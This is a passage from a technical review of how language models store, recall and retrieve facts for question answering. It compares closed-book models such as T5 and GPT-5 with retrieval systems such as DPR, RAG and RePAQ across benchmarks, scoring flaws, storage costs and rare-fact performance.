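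A more serious doubt is whether completing a Wikipedia sentence proves that the model stored the fact. A hundred words of context narrow down the possible answers, and a correct guess looks the same as a recalled fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess, and they didn't allow thinking in this test. Some guesses probably remain, so the 95 to 98% may be a little high. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training, and a model may have stored much less from other sources.

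Calderon and colleagues found that models could recognise the answers to reverse questions even when they couldn't produce them. A reverse question starts from B when the model was trained on "A is B". Earlier researchers had found that models often can't answer such questions, and many took this to mean that the models had learned the link in one direction only. But when Calderon and colleagues gave the models the same questions with four possible answers, the reverse questions were no harder than the others.

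A closed-book score is better understood as a measure of what a model can recall from the question alone, and the model may have stored much more. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts that it had encoded. Researchers have often treated a wrong closed-book answer as a sign of missing knowledge, and Roberts and colleagues described their test as a way to determine how much knowledge a model had stored.

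For smaller models, the old interpretation is often correct. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, had failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion weights. Larger Gemma models stored many more facts, but failures of recall made up a larger share of their errors.

T5's improvement with size may likewise have come mainly from storing more facts, though we can't confirm that from its scores alone. The gain from salient span masking is even harder to interpret, because the method both exposed T5 to more facts from Wikipedia and trained it to produce a name or a date from the words around it.

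The encoding test also shows that a text can help a model answer a question without containing the answer. This may partly explain why RAG sometimes answered correctly when none of its retrieved passages contained the answer.

### Thinking before answering

Many current models can write a stretch of text before they answer, which developers call thinking or reasoning. The benefit is easier to explain for a calculation than for a question like the one about Oasis, which has no intermediate steps. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Thinking therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has already stored.

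Rare facts benefit most. For Gemini 3 Pro, the table compares facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The last two rows cover only encoded facts.

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain from thinking | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the rare facts as the popular ones, but without thinking it was much worse at recalling the rare ones. Reverse questions show a similar pattern, with thinking adding 19 points to GPT-5's recall, compared with 12 points on questions in the original order.

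*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined why thinking before answering helps a model recall facts, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One possible reason was that the extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length itself mattered. The benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

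Real thinking still worked better than filler, so its content must matter too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and supplied the facts the model had listed, after removing any statement that gave the answer away. The model again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

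The model can also get these intermediate facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the intermediate facts were right, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. Part of this gap exists because difficult questions cause both kinds of error, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

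Developers mostly use mathematics and programming problems to train models to think. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suspected that this leaves models poorly trained for recall. Adding the instruction "think step-by-step" raised the TriviaQA score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 60.1% to 61.2%. The instruction didn't help the model with mathematics. For the TriviaQA scores, another model extracted the answer from each response, and the answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

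Reinforcement learning then raised the model's score on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 70.0%. The model wrote several attempts at each question, and training made the attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely. The reward did not depend on the quality of the thinking before the answer. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, without reinforcement learning, raised the score only to 63.8%.

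Training on TriviaQA's answers may also have taught the model some facts or the style of the quiz, so other datasets are a fairer test. The score rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA. The model had therefore learned something that carried over to new questions, but it isn't clear what. Its thinking was only slightly longer, at 107 tokens instead of 94, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. The trained model often just stated the right answer sooner.

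On the original SimpleQA, the score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. A model with 20 billion weights may never have stored most of those obscure facts, or it may need a better way of reaching them. Ma and Hewitt didn't test which facts the model had encoded, so we can't tell from their scores which explanation is right.

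## Did the 2020 benchmarks compare the two kinds fairly?

Most open-book systems of 2020 had higher published accuracy than the largest T5, but the comparison had several flaws. Many test questions repeated training questions, exact-match scoring rejected correct answers, and size comparisons often left out the text that an open-book system stores. Open-book systems still mostly do better in fairer comparisons, but the margins change considerably, and the two kinds score about the same on one set of questions.

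### The published scores

The table gives exact match scores for the main systems. The REALM scores are for the version trained on news sentences, the RAG scores are for RAG-Sequence, and the Fusion-in-Decoder scores are for the version with 770 million parameters. A dash means there is no published score.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA, open-domain set | TriviaQA, official Wikipedia set |
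|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORQA | 33.3 | 36.4 | 45.0 | – |
| REALM | 40.4 | 40.7 | – | – |
| DPR | 41.5 | 42.4 | 56.8 | – |
| RAG | 44.5 | 45.2 | 56.8 | 68.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | – | 67.6 | 80.1 |
| T5, 11 billion weights | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| T5, 11 billion, with salient span masking | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 | 60.5 |

The two TriviaQA columns cover different questions. RAG scored 11 points higher on the official set, which Lewis and colleagues attribute to its questions being easier to answer from Wikipedia. On the questions used to test DPR, T5 scored 51.0, below DPR's 56.8. T5's 60.5 comes from the official set, so comparing it with DPR's score wrongly puts T5 ahead.

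Papers also report different scores for T5. The RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder papers both list 36.6 on Natural Questions for T5 with salient span masking, whereas the final version of the paper by Roberts and colleagues gives 34.8. Without the masking, the older figure is 34.5 and the final one is 32.6. The scores probably differ because the training data did. For the final paper, Roberts and colleagues held out a tenth of the training questions and used them to choose the best version of the model. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) reports that the T5 model that scored 36.6 was trained on the held-out questions too.

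Guu and colleagues compared REALM, which depends heavily on salient span masking, with the T5 that scored 34.5 on Natural Questions without it. By the older figures, adding salient span masking to T5 cuts REALM's lead on Natural Questions from 5.9 points to 3.8 and turns its 3.3-point lead on WebQuestions into a 4-point deficit. By the final figures, REALM leads T5 with salient span masking by 5.6 points on Natural Questions, and the two are level on WebQuestions.

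Guu and colleagues said T5 had an advantage too, because its pretraining included more than 100,000 reading comprehension examples from SQuAD, which REALM never saw. But as on TriviaQA, the T5 pretrained without labelled tasks did just as well, scoring 32.8 on Natural Questions compared with 32.6 for the T5 pretrained with them.

### Test questions that repeat training questions

The standard training and test sets are random splits of the same collections. No question appears word for word in both sets, but people often ask the same thing in slightly different words. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel measured how often test questions and answers repeat those in the training set. A program could find the repeated answers, but finding repeated questions took human judgement. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each test set and, for each one, looked up as many as 50 training questions with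 similar answers. Three experts then marked any that asked the same thing and had the same answer. When two people annotated the same 100 questions, they agreed on 93%.

| Test set | Question also in the training set | Answer also in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". A repeated question in Natural Questions had 2.8 versions in the training set on average, so a model had several chances to memorise the answer. This may also be why the T5 that trained on more of the questions scored higher.

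The researchers then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. The table shows the results for Natural Questions, with the older T5.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5, 11 billion, with salient span masking | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
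| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Closest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

T5 had the best score on repeated questions, 77.2%. On questions where neither the question nor the answer recurred, it answered 9.4% correctly, about half as many as DPR. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test set, so they contribute about 0.325 × 77.2 = 25 of T5's 36.6 points, or roughly two-thirds, compared with less than half of Fusion-in-Decoder's points. The overall scores therefore understate how far T5 was behind on new questions. Even the 9.4% may be slightly too high, because the count of repeats didn't include questions repeated from the development set, which this T5 had trained on.

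The last row of the table is a simple lookup. It uses DPR's question vectors to find the training question most similar to the test question, and returns that question's answer. It can only give answers from the training set, yet it matched BART overall. BART's 26.5 is therefore almost no evidence that BART could recall facts from its pretraining. T5's 9.4 is better evidence of recall, because nearly all of those answers must have come from pretraining or from guessing.

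The fall from 77.2 to 9.4 reflects more than memorisation. Countries, small numbers and famous people are more likely to recur as answers, so the new questions tend to have rarer answers and are probably harder. DPR and Fusion-in-Decoder also did much worse on them, although both could look the answers up. Comparing different systems on the same group of questions is therefore safer than comparing one system's scores across groups.

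WebQuestions is an exception to the pattern. On its new questions, T5 scored 22.0, DPR 22.2 and RAG 21.1, while BART scored only 1.6. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel don't explain why T5 did so well. Searching Wikipedia may help less on WebQuestions because its answers are Freebase entries, whereas annotators marked the Natural Questions answers in Wikipedia. The near tie might not hold for the final T5, which scored almost 4 points lower on WebQuestions overall than the version in this test.

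### Correct answers that exact match rejects

Exact match may underestimate the accuracy of a model that writes its own answers. A system that copies from Wikipedia will often use the same words as the reference answer, while T5 may express the same fact differently and be marked wrong. To find out how often this happened, Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that exact match had marked wrong.

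Only 62% of the T5 answers marked wrong were actually wrong. Another 13.3% gave the reference answer in a different form. For example, when asked who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, T5 gave Kate Mulgrew's full name, "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", and scored zero. A further 13.3% were correct answers that the annotators had not listed. The remaining 11.3% were answers to questions that can't be answered without more context, such as who the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland is, which depends on the date.

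After correcting for these errors and removing the unanswerable questions, Roberts and colleagues put T5's accuracy at 57.8%. This figure is not directly comparable with DPR's 41.5%, because they did not correct DPR's score in the same way.

*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest held later in 2020, in which three people rated each answer from eight open-book systems. When these ratings replaced exact match, the accuracy of the five larger systems rose by about 12 or 13 points, which equals 22% to 29% of the answers that exact match had rejected. The corresponding share for T5 is 27%, counting both rephrased and unlisted answers. The raters and questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that strict scoring penalized T5 and good open-book systems about equally, as a share of their rejected answers. Strict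 scoring therefore probably doesn't explain why T5 scored lower.

Many of the mismatches in the contest were trivial, such as "about 930 BCE" instead of "around 930 BCE". Others came from unclear questions. "Who has the most superbowl rings" could refer to a player, anyone including coaches, or a team, and the raters disagreed about which answers to accept. Only about half of the questions met the organisers' test for being unambiguous.

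### How large is an open-book system?

Guu and colleagues wrote that REALM outperformed the largest T5 "while being 30 times smaller". They compared REALM's 330 million weights with T5's 11.3 billion, but left out the text of 13 million passages and the vector for each, which REALM also needs.

DPR's index holds 21 million vectors of 768 numbers each, which take up about 65 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey for Efficient Open Domain Question Answering*, put the whole system at 79.3 gigabytes, with 82% of that for the index, 16% for the text and less than 2% for the networks. T5's weights take up about 45 gigabytes at the same four bytes per number, so DPR needs more storage in total.

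REALM needs less space than DPR. If its vectors have 128 numbers, like those of ORQA, they take about 6.7 gigabytes. With 1.3 gigabytes for the weights and about 13 for the text, as in DPR, the total is roughly 21 gigabytes. By this estimate, REALM would be about half the size of T5 rather than a thirtieth.

The RAG paper similarly compares RAG's 626 million trainable weights with T5's 11 billion. It acknowledges that the Wikipedia index adds about 15 billion numbers that are not trainable. Storing them took about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression.

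Counting only the weights makes some sense as a guide to computation, because T5 uses its large network for every word it writes, while a search compares the question with only a small fraction of the stored vectors. But it is a poor measure of how much space a system needs to hold its facts. Izacard and Grave made a better comparison of this, between the largest T5 and a system that they estimated used roughly as much memory. Their system combined a Fusion-in-Decoder model of 770 million weights with BM25, which needs no passage vectors. It scored 44.1 on Natural Questions, compared with 36.6 for T5.

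DPR's index can also be made smaller. *Efficient Passage Retrieval with Hashing for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) describes a version that represents each passage with one-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. This reduced the index from 65 gigabytes to 2 without loss of accuracy on Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

### A contest with a storage limit

The organisers of the EfficientQA contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in December 2020, measured the complete disk image of each entry, including the software, the weights and any stored text. Teams could use the space however they liked. The organisers tested the entries on new questions, which they had collected in the same way as Natural Questions and kept hidden. Eighteen teams submitted 39 entries.

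The table shows the leading entries. The human score is the share of answers that the raters judged definitely correct. A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte, and a MiB slightly more than a megabyte.

| Limit | Entry | Exact match | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Microsoft | 54.0 | 65.8 |
| None | Facebook AI | 53.9 | 67.4 |
| 6 GiB | Facebook AI, Paris and London | 53.3 | 65.2 |
| 500 MiB | University College London and Facebook AI | 33.4 | 39.4 |
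| 500 MiB | NAVER Clova | 32.1 | 42.2 |
| Smallest system with at least 25% | University College London and Facebook AI | 26.8 | 32.5 |

All of these systems look up stored text, but the organisers also supplied closed-book baselines. In the 6 GiB track, a T5 with 3 billion weights took up 5.65 gigabytes and answered 28% of questions correctly, while the best open-book entry scored 53.3%. In the 500 MiB track, a T5 with 60 million weights scored 17.6%, about half the score of the two leading entries.

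The T5 models were only baselines, but compressing a larger one would hardly have closed the gap in the 6 GiB track. Even without a storage limit, the largest T5 had scored at most 36.6 on the original Natural Questions, and DPR and REALM both scored about 5 points lower on the contest's questions than on the original ones.

The Facebook team in the 6 GiB track cut its collection from 26 million passages to 18.8 million by removing unpromising articles. It also shortened the vectors from 768 numbers to 256 and stored each number in two bits, so each vector took 64 bytes instead of 3,072. All the vectors together took about 1.2 gigabytes, the compressed text 2.2 and the networks 1.6. *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes the same methods for shrinking an index. The team's system scored less than a point below the winner of the unlimited track, so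 most of DPR's 79 gigabytes evidently added little to its accuracy.

The 500 MiB track required larger cuts. NAVER Clova kept only 1.2 million of Wikipedia's 21 million passages and used one small network as both retriever and reader. The team from University College London and Facebook stored 2.3 million generated questions with their answers instead of passages, along with the questions from Natural Questions. Its system returned the answer to the stored question that best matched the new one.

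The London team's entry won by exact match, but NAVER's won by the human ratings. Min and colleagues concluded that the order of two systems can change when their exact match scores differ by about a point or less. REALM's 40.4 and DPR's 41.5 are about that close.

Min and colleagues examined 50 errors by the London team's system and found that 47 came from matching the wrong stored question. For example, it confused "don't it make you feel like dancing" with "you make me feel like dancing". The system was also sometimes right by luck, as when it matched a question about which Republican was running for mayor of Phoenix with one about who the current mayor was, and the answer to both was the same person.

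The smallest winning system took up 29 megabytes, less than a hundredth of the space of the T5 baseline with similar accuracy. It stored 40,000 generated questions in addition to the existing ones. The compression is impressive, but repeated questions probably helped a great deal. A similar system that looked up only training questions scored 27.9 on the development set of the original Natural Questions.

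### The same facts memorised and looked up

*PAQ* (Lewis, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger version of the London team's collection. PAQ, short for "Probably Asked Questions", contains 65 million questions with answers, all generated from Wikipedia. One model selected the 10 million passages people were most likely to ask about. Other models then picked out possible answers in each passage and wrote questions for them. Fusion-in-Decoder answered each question without being given the original passage, and the researchers discarded the question if this answer differed from the generated one. About three-quarters of the 279 million generated questions failed this test.

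The filter mattered more than the number of questions. In one experiment, a system scored 30.6 on the Natural Questions development set with 58 million unfiltered question-answer pairs, and 44.3 with the 14 million that passed the filter. Some flawed questions still passed the filter; in a sample of 50 questions from the finished collection, 82% accurately reflected the passage and gave enough detail to find the answer.

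RePAQ, the system that searches PAQ, uses a dense retriever like DPR's but compares the user's question with the questions in PAQ instead of with passages. A reranker can then choose among the best 50 matches. RePAQ scored 47.7 on Natural Questions, higher than RAG but lower than Fusion-in-Decoder. It didn't have to read passages when it answered, because other models had already read them to generate the questions. Without the reranker, one version answered 1,400 questions per second, compared with 0.5 for the larger Fusion-in-Decoder. However, RePAQ can only answer questions similar to ones in its collection. For 32% of the questions it was asked, none of the best 50 matches had the right answer.

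PAQ also allows a more direct comparison of the two ways of storing knowledge, because a closed-book model can train on the same pairs that RePAQ looks up. The researchers trained BART on all of PAQ and then on Natural Questions. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, and "repeated" refers only to that dataset's training set.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
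|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on Natural Questions | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| BART, trained on PAQ, then Natural Questions | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |
| RePAQ, without reranker | 41.7 | 65.4 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| RePAQ, with reranker | 47.3 | 73.5 | 39.7 | 26.0 |

Training on PAQ brought BART close to the largest T5, which has 27 times as many weights. But RePAQ, which looks up the same pairs instead of memorising them, scored 15 points higher than BART overall when used with its reranker. Most of that advantage came from questions that were not in the Natural Questions training set. Even without the reranker, RePAQ answered almost three times as many of the entirely new questions as BART.

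BART has only about 400 million weights, and a larger model might memorise more of PAQ, although training was already slow, taking 70 passes through the data. BART also showed signs of running out of capacity. Its final training on Natural Questions raised its accuracy on repeated questions from 52.8% to 69.8% but lowered its accuracy on entirely new ones from 9.4% to 7.5%, so memorising the benchmark's questions seems to have displaced some of the facts it had learned from PAQ.

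## Which questions does each kind of system get wrong?

A closed-book model answers wrongly when it never stored the fact or, as the tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed, when it stored the fact but can't recall it. An open-book system can also fail because its retriever misses the right passage or because its reader doesn't use a passage that contains the answer.

### Facts that rarely appear in the training text

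Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and the answer, Florence. A program searched 2.1 terabytes of text for these pairs. The counts are rough. When the researchers checked one document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some of it.

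Accuracy rose steeply with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder.

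The researchers also tested whether the documents caused the difference. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions at each level of frequency, deleted all the relevant documents from a training collection, and trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on what remained. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on the full collection. The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the model trained on what remained had less training overall, which may explain a little of the drop.

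*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler measure, monthly visits to the Wikipedia page of the question's subject. Its dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. For most kinds of fact, models answered questions about popular subjects more accurately. Questions about countries were an exception, probably because a model can often guess the country from the subject's name.

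The two teams disagreed about whether larger models would solve the problem of rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion weights, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for a version of GPT-3, so Mallen and colleagues concluded that size mainly helps with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts also improved steadily with size, but very slowly. By their estimate, BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> weights to match people or a good open-book system on the Natural Questions items that have fewer than 100 relevant documents. In their introduction they give 10<sup>15</sup> as an example, still thousands of times larger than BLOOM.

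dos Santos, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Prompts*, report closed-book T5 scores that fit this picture. Increasing the model from 60 million to 770 million weights raised exact match on TriviaQA from 21.4 to 32.0. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions that includes many obscure subjects, it rose only from 23.6 to 26.7.

Current models have done better than these forecasts predicted. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, with far fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> weights. Those facts may have been more common in its training text than the rarest ones in the 2022 studies, so the results are not directly comparable. But the 2022 estimate varied only the size of one family of models, with the same training text and methods.

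The same tests showed that a subject's popularity still matters, though now more for recall than for storage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on PopQA, and all five changed their first answer more readily when the subject was obscure. A 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describes persistent failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

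### When retrieval helps with rare facts

Passages help most with rare facts, which models recall least well. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia text around the answer, accuracy was highest on rare facts, as it was for people. Giving models three passages retrieved by BM25 also improved accuracy at every level of frequency, especially for rare facts, although BM25 found the answer slightly less often for those facts.

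Retrieval can also introduce errors. Mallen and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers to PopQA questions with and without the top passage from Contriever, a dense retriever.

| | Correct with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong alone | 17% | 49% |

The passage corrected 17% of the answers and made another 10% incorrect, for a net gain of 7 points. Its quality explains most of the difference. The passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it corrected an error, but in only 14% of the cases where it introduced one.

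The answers that retrieval spoiled were mostly about popular subjects, so the researchers tried retrieving only for unpopular ones. They used separate questions to set a popularity threshold for each kind of fact, and let GPT-3 rely on its weights for subjects above the threshold. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote its own background passage when it did not retrieve one. This version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

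Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gained little from this rule, because they could answer so few questions without retrieval that retrieving was nearly always better. The right threshold therefore depends on the model, and one chosen for GPT-3 would probably make a current model search too often. Page visits are also an imperfect guide, since they measure interest in a subject, not whether the model can recall a particular fact about it.

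### Names that a dense retriever confuses

Dense retrievers, like closed-book models, do poorly with rare names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from facts in the Wikidata database, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" It has 24 kinds of question, with up to 1,000 examples of each. The table shows top-20 accuracy in percent.

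| Questions | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four collections | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| "Where was … born?" | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| "Who is …'s child?" | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| "Who is the author of …?" | 75.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |

For the question about Arve Furset, a Norwegian composer, DPR's top passages were about Gard Agdi, Yrsa and Arvid Noe. When asked who created the television series *Veep*, it returned passages about Beep the Meep, an alien in a *Doctor Who* comic strip. BM25 matches the name itself, so it is much less likely to make such mistakes. REALM's pretraining on hidden names did not solve the problem. In a separate test with longer passages, REALM averaged 59.9%, compared with 79.5% for BM25.

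DPR did well on names that appear often in Wikipedia and much worse on rare ones, while BM25's accuracy depended less on frequency. Among names of similar frequency, DPR also did better on those from its training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

Training DPR on the same kind of question largely closed the gap, even for new names. Sciavolino and colleagues trained it on up to 8,000 birthplace questions that shared no names with the test questions, and its accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%. Training only the passage encoder raised it to 72.8%, but training only the question encoder raised it to 45.4%. Before this training, DPR had placed the passages that answer birthplace questions close together, so moving the question's vector could do little to pick out the right person. REALM and RAG keep their passage vectors fixed when they train on questions, which limits how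 well they can correct this kind of error.

The improvement didn't carry over well to other questions. After training on birthplaces, DPR averaged 56.2% on all of EntityQuestions, still far below BM25, and its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%. Training on both kinds of question preserved more of its Natural Questions accuracy but lowered the EntityQuestions average to 47.4%.

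Training on more varied passages helped more. The researchers trained DPR on part of PAQ, the collection of generated questions, then fixed its passage vectors and trained a separate question encoder for each kind of question. This averaged 68.4%, compared with 61.6% when the passage encoder was trained on Natural Questions. Shavarani and Sarkar (2024), in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, identify the names in the question and fetch documents about them, rather than comparing the whole question with passages. Their method answered such questions more accurately.

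### How many sets of documents can one vector size retrieve?

A retriever that uses one vector per text can't separate every possible set of documents, even with ideal training. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on the vector size needed to do so in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*.

Suppose a retriever should be able to return any *k* of a collection's *n* documents as its top results. Each document and each question is represented by a unit vector in *d* dimensions. For every set of *k* documents, there must be a question whose dot product with each document in the set is at least 2γ higher than with any document outside it. This gap allows for small errors, such as those from compressing the vectors.

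1. Take two different sets, *S* and *T*, with question vectors *u<sub>S</sub>* and *u<sub>T</sub>*. Choose a document *i* that is only in *S* and a document *j* that is only in *T*. The question for *S* must score *i* above *j* by at least 2γ, and the question for *T* must score *j* above *i* by at least 2γ.
2. Adding these two requirements gives $(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge4\gamma$, where *v<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* are the documents' vectors. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the two question vectors must be at least 2γ apart.
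3. A ball of radius γ around each question vector therefore doesn't overlap any of the others. All these balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In *d* dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power *d*. The large ball therefore has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)<sup>*d*</sup> small ones, and there has to be one for every set.

The number of sets of *k* documents is $\binom{n}{k}$, so

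$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^d,\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.1, which the researchers consider typical, two-dimensional vectors can represent at most 11<sup>2</sup> = 121 questions. Seventeen documents form 136 pairs, so at least one pair could not be retrieved by any question.

The limit hardly matters for a question with one right passage. For 21 million passages, the size of DPR's collection, the formula requires only 8 numbers per vector when *k* is 1 and 123 when *k* is 20. When *k* is 1,000, it requires more than 4,500, which is more than the 4,096 in the largest common embedding models. The result also depends on the gap. Without a gap, about 2*k* numbers are enough for a collection of any size, but the vectors may need unlimited precision.

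Real systems need larger vectors than the formula suggests. Weller and colleagues directly adjusted the vectors of imaginary documents and questions, without any text, until every pair of documents had a question that retrieved it. With 100 documents, each vector needed about 19 numbers, while the formula gives a minimum of 4. Extending the trend suggests that vectors of 768 numbers could cover all pairs of about 1.7 million documents, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiment, where the largest vectors had 45 numbers.

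The researchers then wrote a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short texts about what people like and questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct texts, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair from a set of 46 texts. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46. The table gives recall, the percentage of correct texts that appear among the top results.

| Retriever | 50,000 texts, top 100 | 46 texts, top 2 |
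|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever, the best single-vector model | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The theorem can't explain these scores by itself. Vectors of 12 numbers are enough for the 46 texts when the numbers are adjusted directly, yet models with thousands of numbers failed. Training a model on similar questions barely helped, although a model trained on the test questions themselves learned them almost perfectly. The models evidently don't learn to represent each preference separately, even when their vectors are large enough.

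BM25 did well because the questions repeat words from the texts. Replacing the items with synonyms in the smaller version lowered BM25's score by more than 89%, to below most of the single-vector models, and Qwen3's by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly with the 46 original texts in its prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieval rather than reading.

### Right passages that the model doesn't use

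An open-book system can also fail after successful retrieval. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured this with four models of 360 million to 7 billion weights, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each model first answered without passages. Questions it answered correctly counted as known, and the rest as unknown. It then answered again with passages from a dense retriever, and once more with a passage that contained the answer placed first. The table gives exact match scores, in percent, for the 756 questions for which the collection held such a passage.

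| Model size | Unknown questions, ordinary retrieval | Unknown questions, answer in passage | Known questions, ordinary retrieval | Known questions, answer in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| 7 billion | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Even when given a passage that contained the answer, the largest model got only 14.6% of the unknown questions right. It also got 41.6% of the known questions wrong with these passages, and 51.2% wrong with ordinary retrieval. Known questions made up 18.5% of the total for this model, so ordinary retrieval lowered its overall score by about 3 points, while the passages with answers raised it by about 4.

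Some of these failures come from the scoring. One model answered that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889", and exact match counted this as wrong because the reference answer was just "1889". Accepting such answers would raise the 7-billion-weight model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact match probably also overstates the losses on known questions, since a model may give a bare name without a passage and a full sentence with one. Some passages may also have contained the answer only by accident.

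Other failures were real errors. One model was given a passage naming the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* but replied that it could not tell from the context who the composer was. Another model, asked who directed *Schindler's List*, named the actor Liam Neeson. Refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, and another 61% were answers that, according to an automatic check, had little to do with the passage.

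The overall loss from retrieval probably doesn't apply to small models in general. Pandey used only about 2% of Wikipedia, and the dense retriever's top five passages contained the answer for just 16.3% of the questions. The four models were also compressed, although an uncompressed Llama model with 8 billion weights showed a similar loss on 200 questions. By contrast, Ram and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model did much better with passages that DPR retrieved from all of Wikipedia.

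### Passages that suppress a known answer

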